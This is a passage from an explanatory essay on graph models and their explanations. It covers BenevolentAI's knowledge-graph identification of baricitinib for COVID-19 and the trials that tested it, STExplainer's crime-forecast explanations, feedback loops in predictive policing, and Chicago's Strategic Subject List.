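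The direction of a change in gene activity was also a weak test of the chains. Ibudilast inhibits the PDE4 enzymes, yet the activity of the PDE4D gene rose. The researchers suggest that the brain was compensating for the blocked enzyme, as others have reported for a similar drug. They may be right, but a fall in PDE4D activity would also have seemed to support the chain.

Better evidence for ibudilast's route comes from outside the chains. The drug belongs to a class that raises levels of cAMP, a signalling molecule that is low in people with fragile X. The cAMP pathway became more active in the treated mice, and this remained significant after correction for the number of pathways tested. Sudhahar and colleagues also cite a phase 2 trial in which a more selective PDE4D inhibitor improved cognition in patients. Sulindac's chains include weaker links, such as one that connects it to fragile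 X through substance withdrawal because the drug clonidine can relieve both withdrawal and some symptoms of fragile X.

Mouse studies differ on which benefit they attribute to ibudilast. *Computing a cure for fragile-X syndrome* (Mohamad and Lepage, 2024) comments on an experiment in which ibudilast improved the animals' cognition, while a different drug, gaboxadol, improved their behaviour. Researchers could test whether the cAMP route produces the benefit by blocking that pathway in treated mice and seeing whether the improvement disappears. As with TxGNN's case studies, chains for failed drugs would also be a useful comparison.

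### How people and software found baricitinib

In January 2020, BenevolentAI, a London drug discovery company, searched its knowledge graph for an approved drug that might treat COVID-19. Within 48 hours it settled on baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, and it published the suggestion in February. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a 2026 review, counts this among the clearest examples of AI-assisted repurposing later validated clinically. Smith and colleagues, who worked for the company, later described people as playing a large part in the search.

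The graph initially contained little about the new virus, so software extracted about 40,000 relationships from recent papers and added them. The scientists searched the graph for the human proteins most closely connected with the virus and found 556. They then ran a literature search on how viruses enter cells and narrowed the network to proteins that also appeared in the search results. They noticed a small cluster around clathrin-mediated endocytosis, the process that also appears in the bitolterol path, and guessed that the virus used it to get into cells.

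They added more proteins connected with endocytosis, then others connected with inflammation, because severe COVID-19 involves an overactive immune response. They queried the graph only after adding these proteins, searching for approved drugs that inhibit both an endocytosis protein and an inflammation protein. The query returned 16 drugs.

People also chose among the 16, mainly by asking whether an ordinary dose could block the target proteins. For the antiviral effect, an important target was AAK1, an enzyme that helps to regulate endocytosis. Smith and colleagues give each drug's binding strength as a pKd, which converts into a concentration:

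$$K_d = 10^{-\text{pKd}}$$

Baricitinib's pKd of 7.88 means that it occupies half of the protein at a concentration of about 13 nanomolar (nM). Drugs usually lose potency inside cells, so the scientists estimated the loss from each drug's behaviour at its main target. Multiplying the half-occupancy concentration by this loss gives a rough idea of the concentration needed inside cells.

| Drug | Half of AAK1 occupied at (nM) | Loss of potency in cells | Needed in cells (nM) | Free peak level in blood (nM) |
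|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 11 | 1- to 5-fold | 11–55 | 8 |
| Baricitinib | 13 | 2- to 5-fold | 26–66 | 68 |
| Fedratinib | 35 | 30- to 100-fold | 1,040–3,470 | 170 |
| Ruxolitinib | 3,550 | 7-fold | 24,800 | 45 |

Of these four drugs, only baricitinib has a peak level that reaches the required range, and at the unfavourable end of the estimate it only just does. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not very accurate. Even so, it singled out baricitinib more clearly than anything in the graph's structure did. A path from drug to AAK1 to endocytosis to COVID-19 would have looked equally good for sunitinib, because the path contains no dose information.

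The software gathered scattered facts quickly and let scientists query them together. The scientists supplied the idea of a drug that would act on both the virus and the inflammation, chose what to add to the network, and rejected 15 of the 16 candidates. Smith and colleagues acknowledge considerable guidance from human intuition and knowledge. Their success therefore supports a search in which experts frame the question and check the answer against pharmacology that the graph leaves out. It is poor evidence for letting a GNN rank drugs and explain the top-ranked one, as TxGNN does.

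One success is also little evidence of how often such searches succeed. Smith and colleagues mention another group that used a knowledge graph to identify 41 approved drugs for possible use against COVID-19. The list included steroids, some of which proved effective, and hydroxychloroquine, which generally did not. By mid-2021, Smith and colleagues knew of no randomised trials of the rest.

### Baricitinib in randomised trials

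The first studies in patients were not randomised and reported large benefits. Smith and colleagues report that mortality was 95 percent lower with baricitinib in one Italian study. Doctors in such studies may give a new drug to patients who would have done better anyway, so the large randomised trials deserve far more weight.

| Trial | Comparison | Patients | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | Baricitinib plus remdesivir, or remdesivir plus placebo | 1,033 | Median recovery in 7 days instead of 8 |
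| COV-BARRIER | Baricitinib or placebo, with standard care | 1,525 | 8.1% died within 28 days, against 13.1% |
| RECOVERY | Baricitinib plus usual care, or usual care alone | 8,156 | 12.4% died within 28 days, against 13.6% |

In the double-blind ACTT-2 trial, neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving baricitinib (*Remdesivir and Its Combination With Repurposed Drugs as COVID-19 Therapeutics*). Patients who needed high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation gained most. Their median recovery time was 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without it, according to the review *Janus Kinase Inhibitors and Coronavirus Disease (COVID)-19*. The review also reports that the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

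Smith and colleagues present a 35 percent reduction in mortality as one of ACTT-2's findings, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.39 to 1.09, so the result was compatible with anything from 61 percent fewer deaths to 9 percent more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use of baricitinib with remdesivir in November 2020, based on ACTT-2.

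COV-BARRIER produced clearer evidence on deaths. In the trial, 62 of the 764 patients who received baricitinib died, compared with 100 of the 761 who received a placebo, a reduction of 38 percent. The FDA later fully approved baricitinib for hospitalised adults who need oxygen or ventilation, and *Therapeutic implications of current Janus kinase inhibitors as anti-COVID agents* names ACTT-2 and COV-BARRIER as the supporting trials.

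RECOVERY was much larger and found a smaller benefit. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) reports on patients in 159 British hospitals, half of whom were assigned to take 4 mg of baricitinib a day for up to ten days. After adjustment for age, mortality was 13 percent lower with the drug (confidence interval 1 to 23 percent). The unadjusted difference is about one life saved for every 81 patients treated. Patients and doctors knew who was receiving baricitinib, but this matters less when the outcome is death.

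Abani and colleagues then combined RECOVERY with eight earlier trials of baricitinib and related drugs. The earlier trials alone had suggested a 43 percent reduction in deaths, but adding RECOVERY lowered the estimate to 20 percent, based on 11,888 patients. Manoharan and Lee (2024), in *Baricitinib statistically significantly reduced COVID-19-related mortality*, pooled five placebo-controlled trials and also found fewer deaths with the drug. Some smaller studies found no benefit, according to *Antivirals in COVID-19*, but the randomised evidence as a whole supports a modest reduction in mortality.

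### An effective drug with an uncertain mechanism

The trials confirmed that baricitinib helps, but they did not test why. BenevolentAI had proposed two mechanisms. The anti-inflammatory one was already well known, since baricitinib treats arthritis by blocking JAK1 and JAK2, enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals. The antiviral one was new. BenevolentAI proposed that the drug would also block AAK1 and related enzymes and so keep the virus out of cells.

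Laboratory work gives the antiviral idea some support. The 2026 review reports that experiments confirmed baricitinib's activity against AAK1 and two related enzymes, and Smith and colleagues cite antiviral effects in small clusters of human liver cells. Neither result shows that the effect in patients is large enough to save lives, and the drug's narrow margin at normal doses is a reason to doubt that it is.

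The clinical evidence fits the anti-inflammatory mechanism better. Steroids and drugs that block interleukin-6, an inflammatory signal, also reduce deaths from severe COVID-19, though they were not chosen to keep the virus out of cells. In ACTT-2, every patient was already receiving an antiviral, and adding baricitinib still sped up recovery. Five of the eight earlier trials in the pooled analysis tested ruxolitinib or tofacitinib, which also block JAK enzymes. Ruxolitinib binds AAK1 about 270 times more weakly than baricitinib does, according to Smith and colleagues' own figures.

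Smith and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the ACTT-4 trial, which compared baricitinib with the steroid dexamethasone in patients who were all receiving remdesivir. The organisers stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a difference. But in COV-BARRIER, baricitinib improved on standard care even though 79 percent of patients were taking steroids. Smith and colleagues speculate that baricitinib's antiviral effect explains the benefit in COV-BARRIER, whereas patients in ACTT-4 were already getting an antiviral effect from remdesivir.

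Comparing ACTT-4 with COV-BARRIER does not establish that baricitinib has an antiviral effect. ACTT-4 tested baricitinib in place of a steroid, while most patients in COV-BARRIER received it in addition to one. Two anti-inflammatory drugs could work equally well alone and better together without any effect on the virus. A randomised comparison of baricitinib with ruxolitinib in patients not taking another antiviral would be more informative, because only baricitinib should reach AAK1 at a normal dose. The two drugs also differ in other ways, so attributing a difference in deaths to an antiviral effect would still require supporting measurements of the virus.

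## Explaining a graph neural network's crime forecast

The baricitinib trials counted deaths, which BenevolentAI's graph could not influence. Crime forecasts lack such an outside check. Researchers score a forecast against the crimes that police later record, and the model's input is earlier records from the same police force. If those records misrepresent crime, a forecast can score well and have a faithful explanation, yet both will repeat the distortion.

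### From a city map to a graph

Researchers turn a city into a graph by dividing it into areas and making each area a node. *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Deng and Ning, 2021) lists models that use police precincts, communities, zip codes or grid cells, some of them smaller than 0.2 square kilometres.

The researchers then count the recorded crimes in each area. In *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks*, the entry $X_{t,r,c}$ is the number of crimes of type $c$ in region $r$ on day $t$, so every node has a time series for each type of crime. The interval length depends on how many crimes are recorded. *Harnessing Rich Multi-Modal Data for Spatial-Temporal Homophily-Embedded Graph Learning Across Domains* (2025) uses four-hour intervals for Chicago but whole days for Pittsburgh, which has fewer reports.

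Finally, they draw the edges. The simplest rule connects areas that touch. But as *Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks for Predictive Learning in Urban Computing* points out, crime can also be related in areas that have similar characteristics, so many researchers connect similar areas wherever they are. One measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation between two series of counts $a$ and $b$:

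$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of the two series. In the invented example below, districts A and B have a correlation of 1 because their counts rise and fall together, even though B has half as much recorded crime. A and C have a correlation of 0.

| District | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Correlation with A |
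|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A correlation graph would connect A to B even if they were at opposite ends of the city, and would not connect A to C even if they shared a border.

Jin and colleagues used such a graph for San Francisco in a 2020 paper, which Agarwal and colleagues cite as their example of crime forecasting. According to Deng and Ning, the model has three parts. A graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN, summarises a sequence of correlation graphs. A second network, designed for sequences, tracks how the summaries change over time, and a third, of a kind used for images, produces the forecasts. The data were weekly counts of four types of crime between 2003 and 2019. Deng and Ning don't describe any part of the model that explains its forecasts.

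*HAGEN* (2021) argues that no graph fixed in advance can fully capture how crime patterns connect districts. Its model learns the edges during training and links each district to the few it scores as most similar.

The rule for drawing edges limits what an explanation can mean. An edge between touching squares means only that they are neighbours. A correlation edge means that the records of two districts rise and fall together, perhaps because both fill with visitors on Saturdays or because one police unit runs operations in both.

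### How STExplainer selects places and days

*Explainable Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Tang, Xia and Huang, 2023) presents STExplainer, a model that selects the influential parts of its graph as it forecasts. For crime, the graph's nodes are 3 km by 3 km squares, with edges between neighbouring squares. The model uses 30 days of counts for four types of crime to forecast the next day's counts.

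Tang and colleagues use two graphs, one that connects squares and one that connects days, because a single graph with a node for every square on every day would be very large. For Chicago's 168 squares over 30 days, that graph would have 5,040 nodes and about 25 million possible connections. The two smaller graphs have about 29,000 in total.

This saves computing time but makes the explanations less specific. Each node in the graph of squares summarises all 30 days, and each node in the graph of days summarises the whole city. An explanation can identify a neighbouring square and a particular day, but it cannot show that the forecast depended on what happened in that square on that day.

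The selection works as follows:

1. Message passing over both complete graphs gives every square and every day a list of numbers.
2. For each edge, a small neural network reads the lists at both ends and calculates a probability of keeping the edge.
3. The model keeps or drops each edge at random according to its probability.
4. Message passing runs again along the remaining edges, and the model makes its forecast.

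Training adjusts the probabilities according to a principle called the information bottleneck. The selected subgraph should contain as much information as possible about future crime counts and as little as possible about the rest of the graph:

$$\min \; -I(Y, G_S) + \beta \, I(G, G_S)$$

$Y$ stands for the future counts, $G$ for the full graph and $G_S$ for the selected subgraph. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $\beta$ sets the penalty for a longer explanation.

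Suppose a short explanation contains 0.8 bits of information about tomorrow's crime and 3 bits about the graph, while a long one contains 0.9 and 6 bits. With $\beta = 0.1$, the short explanation scores $-0.8 + 0.3 = -0.5$ and the long one $-0.9 + 0.6 = -0.3$, so the short one is preferred because its score is lower. With $\beta = 0.01$, the scores are $-0.77$ and $-0.84$, so the long one is preferred.

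Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real city, so Tang and colleagues replace them with approximations. The forecasting error stands in for the first term. For the second, each edge with probability $p$ adds a penalty:

$$p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

The penalty is zero when $p$ equals a target $r$, which falls during training. In one of the settings Tang and colleagues tried, $r$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3. At a target of 0.3, the penalty is 0.79 for an edge with a probability of 0.9 and 0.12 for an edge with a probability of 0.1. The model will set an edge's probability of being kept near 1 only if doing so improves the forecast enough to offset the higher penalty.

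### Information that bypasses the explanation

STExplainer's forecast also uses information from outside the selected edges. Its last step combines the results of message passing with the raw crime counts, the day of the week and a learned list of numbers for each square. If a square has had high counts for years, its learned list can carry this into the forecast without using any edge. An analyst who sees two neighbouring squares highlighted could therefore easily overestimate how much they contributed.

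The choice of edges could also conceal information. Tang and colleagues based STExplainer's edge selection partly on GSAT, the self-explaining model that Azzolin, Teso and colleagues later trained to give meaningless explanations with little loss of accuracy. In both models, the part that selects edges first processes the whole graph, so STExplainer could have the same problem. Tang and colleagues report no test that would detect it.

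They do measure how much the selected subgraph matters to the forecast. Their measure, fidelity, is the average change in the forecast after removing the explanation. In lighter notation,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} \big|f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big|$$

where $S_i$ is the explanation for graph $G_i$, $f$ is the model and $Q$ is the number of graphs. Sparsity is the average share of nodes that the explanation leaves out:

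$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\Big(1-\frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\Big)$$

If removing three of 12 squares lowers a forecast from 4 robberies to 2.5, fidelity is 1.5 and sparsity is 0.75. Higher is better for both. Readers need to consider them together, because an explanation that included all 12 squares might have high fidelity but would have a sparsity of zero.

Fidelity depends on the units of the forecast. A change of half a robbery adds the same amount to the average whether a square's forecast is 1 robbery or 10, although it is 50% of the first forecast and 5% of the second. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also found with GSAT that deleting the explanation is a weak way to detect false explanations.

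Tang and colleagues claim in their abstract that STExplainer offers better explainability than rival methods on both traffic and crime data, but they report sparsity and fidelity scores only for a set of traffic counts from California. STExplainer did better on that set than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask. They did not compare it with randomly chosen edges, which had matched or beaten established methods in the 2022 audit.

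A separate test of forecasting accuracy partly fills this gap. On traffic data, randomly dropping 30 or 50 percent of the edges gave more accurate forecasts than keeping them all, and STExplainer's learned selection gave more accurate forecasts still. STExplainer had apparently found edges that mattered for traffic, but there is no equivalent result for crime.

### The crime results and one map of Chicago

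Tang and colleagues tested the crime forecasts on New York records from 2014 and 2015 and Chicago records from 2016 and 2017. The table compares STExplainer with a historical average and with ST-SHN, an earlier crime GNN that had the second-lowest average error in both cities. Average error is measured in number of crimes, and percentage error is relative to the recorded count.

| Method | New York: average error | New York: percentage error | Chicago: average error | Chicago: percentage error |
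|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 1.08 | 62% | 1.26 | 59% |
| ST-SHN | 0.93 | 54% | 1.07 | 51% |
| STExplainer | 0.91 | 52% | 1.03 | 50% |

STExplainer had the lowest errors, so its built-in explanations did not make it less accurate. But its average error was only 0.02 crimes lower than ST-SHN's in New York and 0.04 lower in Chicago. Compared with forecasting from the historical average, its average error was 16 percent lower in New York and 18 percent lower in Chicago. Its forecasts were still off by about half the recorded count.

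A commander might reasonably prefer the historical average. She can explain it to a resident in one sentence, and she does not need an algorithm to find out why it is high. The more accurate forecast is worth using only if it leads her to send patrols to better places, and an error measured over three-kilometre squares does not show whether it would.

The evidence about explanations of crime forecasts comes from a single case study, in which Tang and colleagues mapped the connections that STExplainer kept in Chicago. Squares 118 and 129 were connected, as were squares 141 and 142, and each pair had similar shops, services and other points of interest. Square 119, which is mostly water, was relatively isolated. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations capture how areas of the city function.

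The map makes the explanations plausible, but it's weak evidence that they're faithful to the model. Neighbouring squares often resemble each other, and the original graph had edges only between neighbours, so a random selection of edges might also have connected many similar squares. The case study also doesn't test whether removing the edge between squares 118 and 129 would change either forecast.

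Tang and colleagues report no evaluation by police officers or residents, so their paper gives no evidence that the explanations would help an analyst recognise a bad forecast.

Newer work uses terms like "interpretable" more loosely. *Crime Hotspot Prediction Using Deep Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zubair et al., 2025) describes a GNN for Chicago that produces "interpretable heat maps" of crime hotspots. These maps make it easy to see where the model expects crime, but they do not explain why it expects crime there. An officer who wanted the reason would still need a method like STExplainer's.

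### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts, Harbour and Parkside, each have 100 offences a week. Nobody reports them, so the police record only what patrols discover, and each patrol discovers two offences a week. The city has ten patrols, and for reasons no longer known, six work in Harbour and four in Parkside.

The police record 12 crimes in Harbour and 8 in Parkside. The table shows two ways to assign patrols based on recorded crime. Under the proportional rule, each district's share of the patrols matches its share of the previous week's recorded crimes. Under the hotspot rule, one patrol moves each week to the district with more recorded crime. Each cell gives Harbour's number before Parkside's.

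| Week | Proportional rule: patrols | Proportional rule: recorded crimes | Hotspot rule: patrols | Hotspot rule: recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 | 7 and 3 | 14 and 6 |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 |
| 4 | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 | 9 and 1 | 18 and 2 |

The proportional rule preserves the original imbalance indefinitely, and the hotspot rule makes it worse. Under the proportional rule, a model that forecast 12 crimes for Harbour and 8 for Parkside would be exactly right every week, so no test against police records would reveal a problem.

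*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyses a version of this process that includes chance. It represents two districts by balls of two colours in an urn. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and a patrol goes to the matching district. If the patrol discovers a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, which makes that district more likely to be drawn again. When both districts have the same amount of crime, the early draws largely determine how the patrols end up divided. When one district has slightly more crime, it eventually receives nearly all the patrols.

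Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, showed a similar effect with real records. They applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting tool, to police drug records from Oakland, California. The algorithm estimates the risk in each grid cell from the times and places of past crimes, and is not a graph model. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm repeatedly flagged areas where police had already recorded many drug crimes. Policing based on its forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac simulated police finding additional crimes in the targeted areas, the algorithm's risk estimates for those areas rose further.

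A GNN trained on the records from Harbour and Parkside would have the same problem. A faithful explanation of its high forecast for Harbour would show Harbour's high counts in recent weeks. Deleting those counts would lower the forecast, so the explanation would score well on fidelity. But the explanation could not show the patrols, because the graph contains no information about them. In a model like STExplainer, the learned numbers for the square could even reflect a long history of heavy patrols, and the highlighted edges do not show those numbers.

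Fairness preservation would not expose the problem either, because it compares the explanation with the model and does not check the records. An analyst needs the number of patrols next to each count. She would then see that Harbour and Parkside both had two recorded crimes per patrol in every week of the table, and that the records gave no reason to treat them differently.

### Crimes that victims report

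Defenders of crime forecasting can reply that the example leaves out reports from victims. Police usually learn about a burglary or car theft because the victim calls them, wherever the patrols are. Models that forecast such crimes should depend much less on past patrols.

To test this reply, suppose that victims in each district report 40 of the 100 offences and that each patrol still discovers two others. In the first week, the police record 52 crimes in Harbour and 48 in Parkside. Let $s$ be Harbour's share of the patrols. Under the proportional rule, its share in the following week is

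$$s' = \frac{40 + 20s}{100} = 0.4 + 0.2s$$

Harbour's share falls from 60 percent to 52 percent, then to 50.4 percent, and keeps moving towards an equal split. The reply works well here because the victims' reports correct the original imbalance within a few weeks.

The result depends on how the police use the forecast. Under the hotspot rule, Harbour's lead of 52 to 48 is enough for the police to send another patrol there, and by the fourth week Harbour has nine patrols and 58 recorded crimes to Parkside's 42. Ensign and colleagues also find that reports from residents weaken the feedback but cannot eliminate it.

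Victims must also be equally willing to report. If residents of Parkside trust the police less and report only 20 offences while those of Harbour still report 40, the proportional rule gives

$$s' = \frac{40 + 20s}{80} = 0.5 + 0.25s$$

which settles at two-thirds. Harbour ends up with two-thirds of the patrols although the districts have the same amount of crime. This time the error comes from the reports themselves, and it leaves Parkside's victims with too little protection. Comparing crimes per patrol would not help either, because the police now record eight per patrol in both districts, as if the patrols were in the right places.

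How convincing the reply is also depends on the type of crime. It is most convincing for burglary and car theft, and least convincing for drug possession, where there is usually no victim to call the police. For some datasets it fails completely. *Harnessing Rich Multi-Modal Data for Spatial-Temporal Homophily-Embedded Graph Learning Across Domains* uses arrest records as its Pittsburgh "crime" data, covering anything from serious felonies to failing to appear for trial. Even when a victim reports a crime, it enters these data only if the police make an arrest. For Chicago, the paper uses recorded incidents, so a high count means something different in each city.

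Ensign and colleagues propose giving discovered crimes less weight in places where a patrol was more likely to be. In the original example without victims' reports, dividing Harbour's 12 crimes by its 60 percent share of the patrols and Parkside's eight by its 40 percent share gives 20 for each, which removes the imbalance. It would be a mistake to apply this correction to victims' reports, because they do not depend on patrols in the same way. The police would therefore need to know how they learned of each crime and where their patrols had been. An explanation that included both facts would be more useful to a resident challenging a patrol pattern than a list of influential squares.

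### Police use of graph neural networks

Agarwal and colleagues wrote that GNNs were increasingly being deployed in criminal justice, but the research on crime forecasting offers little support for this. Deng and Ning list 20 deep learning models for crime prediction, including Jin and colleagues' GNN, and every evaluation in their table measures accuracy on past data. Tang and colleagues name no police force that uses STExplainer, and they argue that the opacity of such models hinders their use in allocating resources and making policy.

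There is better evidence that police have used simpler tools. PredPol was a commercial product for police forces. Deng and Ning also cite a Pittsburgh study in which simple statistical forecasts were more accurate than many police departments' method at the time of looking up the figure from 12 months earlier. A police force could adopt a GNN without announcing it, so whether any force uses one in 2026 is an open question.

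A police department that uses last year's crime figure as its forecast does not need GNNExplainer or STExplainer, because anyone can see where the forecast comes from. But that figure also depends on where police patrolled last year, and an officer reading it has no more information about those patrols than someone using a GNN does.

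## Chicago's Strategic Subject List

From 2012 to 2019, the Chicago Police Department forecast violence for individuals rather than districts. Its Strategic Subject List (SSL) scored people on how likely they were to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender, and officers visited some of those with high scores at home. The first version was a graph model, though not a GNN, and scored people based on who had been arrested with them. Later versions relied mainly on each person's own record.

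### Scores from a network of arrests

The idea came from Andrew Papachristos, a Yale sociologist who had observed that people who commit crimes with violent associates are at greater risk of violence themselves. Engineers at the Illinois Institute of Technology turned this into a model, and *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes its two inputs. A first-degree link meant that the police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim. A second-degree link meant that the police had arrested a third person with each of them.

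In an invented network, the police arrest four pairs of people:

- Luis and Owen
- Luis and Marcus
- Marcus and Pete
- Marcus and Tom

Owen and Pete later die in shootings. The real model counted links over five years, gave recent ones more weight and fitted a curve on which each extra link added more risk than the one before. A simple example is $1 + 2n^2$, where $n$ is the number of links and a score of 1 is the risk of someone with no links.

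| Person | First-degree link | Second-degree link | Score | Score without the arrest of Marcus and Pete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luis | Owen | Pete, through Marcus | 9 | 3 |
| Marcus | Pete | Owen, through Luis | 9 | 3 |
| Tom | none | Pete, through Marcus | 3 | 1 |

Tom may never have met Pete, yet Pete's death triples his score. Tom's own offences don't enter the calculation at all.

The model is so simple that a list of a person's links completely and faithfully explains their score, but it would not have explained why they were on the police list. On the model's curve, some people with many links had thousands of times the general public's risk. This was probably a statistical artefact, so the engineers capped the scores at 500. A police operations centre then chose the names using both the scores and its own intelligence.

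### The first 426 people

In March 2013, the department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people. Saunders and colleagues, researchers at the RAND Corporation, followed the people on the list for a year. The department had declined to choose people for the list at random, so the researchers had to find similar people who were not on it for comparison. The operations centre had made this easier by leaving off some people with high scores.

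The researchers began with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. From each person's age, arrests, previous police contacts and score, they estimated the probability $p$ of being on the list, and gave the person a weight of

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and someone with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 0.05. The comparison group therefore consisted mostly of people who could easily have been on the list. The listed people still had a higher average score (269 against 209), so the researchers also adjusted for score.

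| Outcome within a year | Listed people relative to similar unlisted people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37–1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28–3.85 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24–6.70 |
| Arrest for a murder | 1.57 | 0.64–3.89 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the intervals follow from the published standard errors. The list had no detectable effect on whether people became victims, but there were too few shootings to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

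The only clear difference was in arrests for shootings, and it is based on just nine listed people and five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, they looked through the list for possible suspects. This could explain the extra arrests, since additional street contact did not account for them. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped police solve more shootings. But the first version estimated the risk of becoming a homicide *victim*, so someone like Tom could come under suspicion because an acquaintance's acquaintance had died.

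Chicago had about four fewer homicides a month after the list appeared. The researchers found similar falls when they set the list's start date to any of the six preceding months, so they attributed the decline to an existing trend. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list.

Commanders had wide discretion and almost no instructions. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. When senior officers gave guidance, it included looking for ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences. Most districts just told officers to contact people on the list, either at home or when they noticed them. One district also delivered letters warning people of their risk.

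The model did not separate people likely to be shot from people likely to shoot others, so an officer visiting someone on the list did not know whether to warn a potential victim or deter a potential gunman.

### How far the network disappeared

The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) dismissed RAND's findings as out of date. It pointed out, correctly, that RAND had not tested the model's accuracy. It also said the department was now using version 5, which was more than three times as accurate as the first version and "nothing like" it. Research had shown that a person's own recent involvement in crime mattered much more than his associates, particularly how often he had been shot or attacked and how often police had arrested him for violence or weapons.

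In May 2017, after a legal fight with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the city released version 5's scores for 398,684 people without their names. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* names eight attributes behind the scores:

- times the person was the victim of a shooting
- times the person was the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
- age at the latest arrest
- arrests for violent offences
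- arrests for drugs
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- gang affiliation
- the trend in recent criminal activity

None of them concerns associates. On this description, version 5 was not a graph model.

Miles Wernick, who led the design, gave South Side Weekly a different account. He said a second step adjusted each person's score according to the scores of people arrested with them. The newspaper had found a teenager in the data who had four drug arrests and had recently been beaten once. He had never been shot and had no arrests for violence or guns, yet he had the maximum score of 500. Wernick looked him up in the full version and said his score was high because relatively many of the people arrested with him had been involved in shootings.

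The released data don't show whose account is right. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) reproduced the scores very accurately from the published attributes, so any adjustment for associates must have been small for most people. For this teenager, one of only 153 people with the maximum score, the adjustment was apparently decisive, so an account of the model that was almost right on average could still be entirely wrong about one person.

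### Age, gangs and the reasons given for a high score

Police officials described the score as a measure of what people had done and what had happened to them. In June 2016, Deputy Chief Jonathan Lewin told WTTW, in *Chicago Police Use Algorithm to Predict, Combat Violence*, that its elements were "common sense" ones, such as whether someone had been shot before. The Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* listed arrests, shootings and affiliations with gang members among the variables. The Chicago Police Department later said on its website that, for its home visits, it considered people at risk because of their specific recent involvement in crime, not because of "generic factors relating to personal attributes".

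Age was the most important factor. Journalists at The New York Times fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much the score changes with each attribute when the others stay the same. Each additional decade of age lowered the score by about 40 points, and nobody over 30 scored 480 or more. Being the victim of an assault or shooting raised the score considerably and had more influence than arrests. Gang affiliation had barely any effect. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that age accounted for roughly 89 percent of the variation in scores.

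The police account could still fairly explain why one young man scored higher than another. Age makes no difference between two men of 20, so if one scores much higher, the reason must be his record or his associates. But the account did not faithfully explain why a young man's score was 450 rather than 350, because age makes a difference of about 100 points between a man of 20 and a man of 45 with identical records.

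Gang membership does not explain high scores in either comparison. According to the regression, deleting it from someone's record would hardly have changed their score, so it was not an important reason for a high one. Official statements also differed on whether the model used gang membership. Chicago magazine reported that the mayor's office said in 2017 that the latest version did not, while the police department confirmed that August that it did.

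Officers had little chance of noticing any of this. Many of the high scorers they met were young men with arrests and a gang label, so any of these facts could have looked like the reason for the score. To separate their effects, an officer would have needed to compare people with similar records and different ages, as the journalists did with almost 400,000 cases. The police computer showed gang affiliation on the same screen as the score, so officers could easily assume that one explained the other. A second screen had graphs explaining the score, but South Side Weekly describes no independent test of whether the graphs were faithful.

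Officers were badly wrong about who had scores. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that one district commander thought about 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. The department had identified 16.3 percent as gang members. Its only training material for commanders dated from version 3 of the model and still listed arrests with other people involved in violence as a factor, although the Inspector General says this was no longer true by version 5.

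The people on the list were less able to check the department's account, because they could not see their scores or compare them with anyone else's. The department could not easily have checked it either, because as late as August 2019 it had not received the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, which calculated the scores and sent them back.

### The case for the list and the case against it

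The police argument for the list starts from the claim that a small share of the population drives violence, as Papachristos told The New York Times. Wernick compared his model to a search engine that finds those people in a mass of records. Without it, a department might not notice that the same man had been shot several times in six months. Shaquon Thomas is an example of someone the list identified. He was a young rapper ranked near the top, and he died in a shooting at 19.

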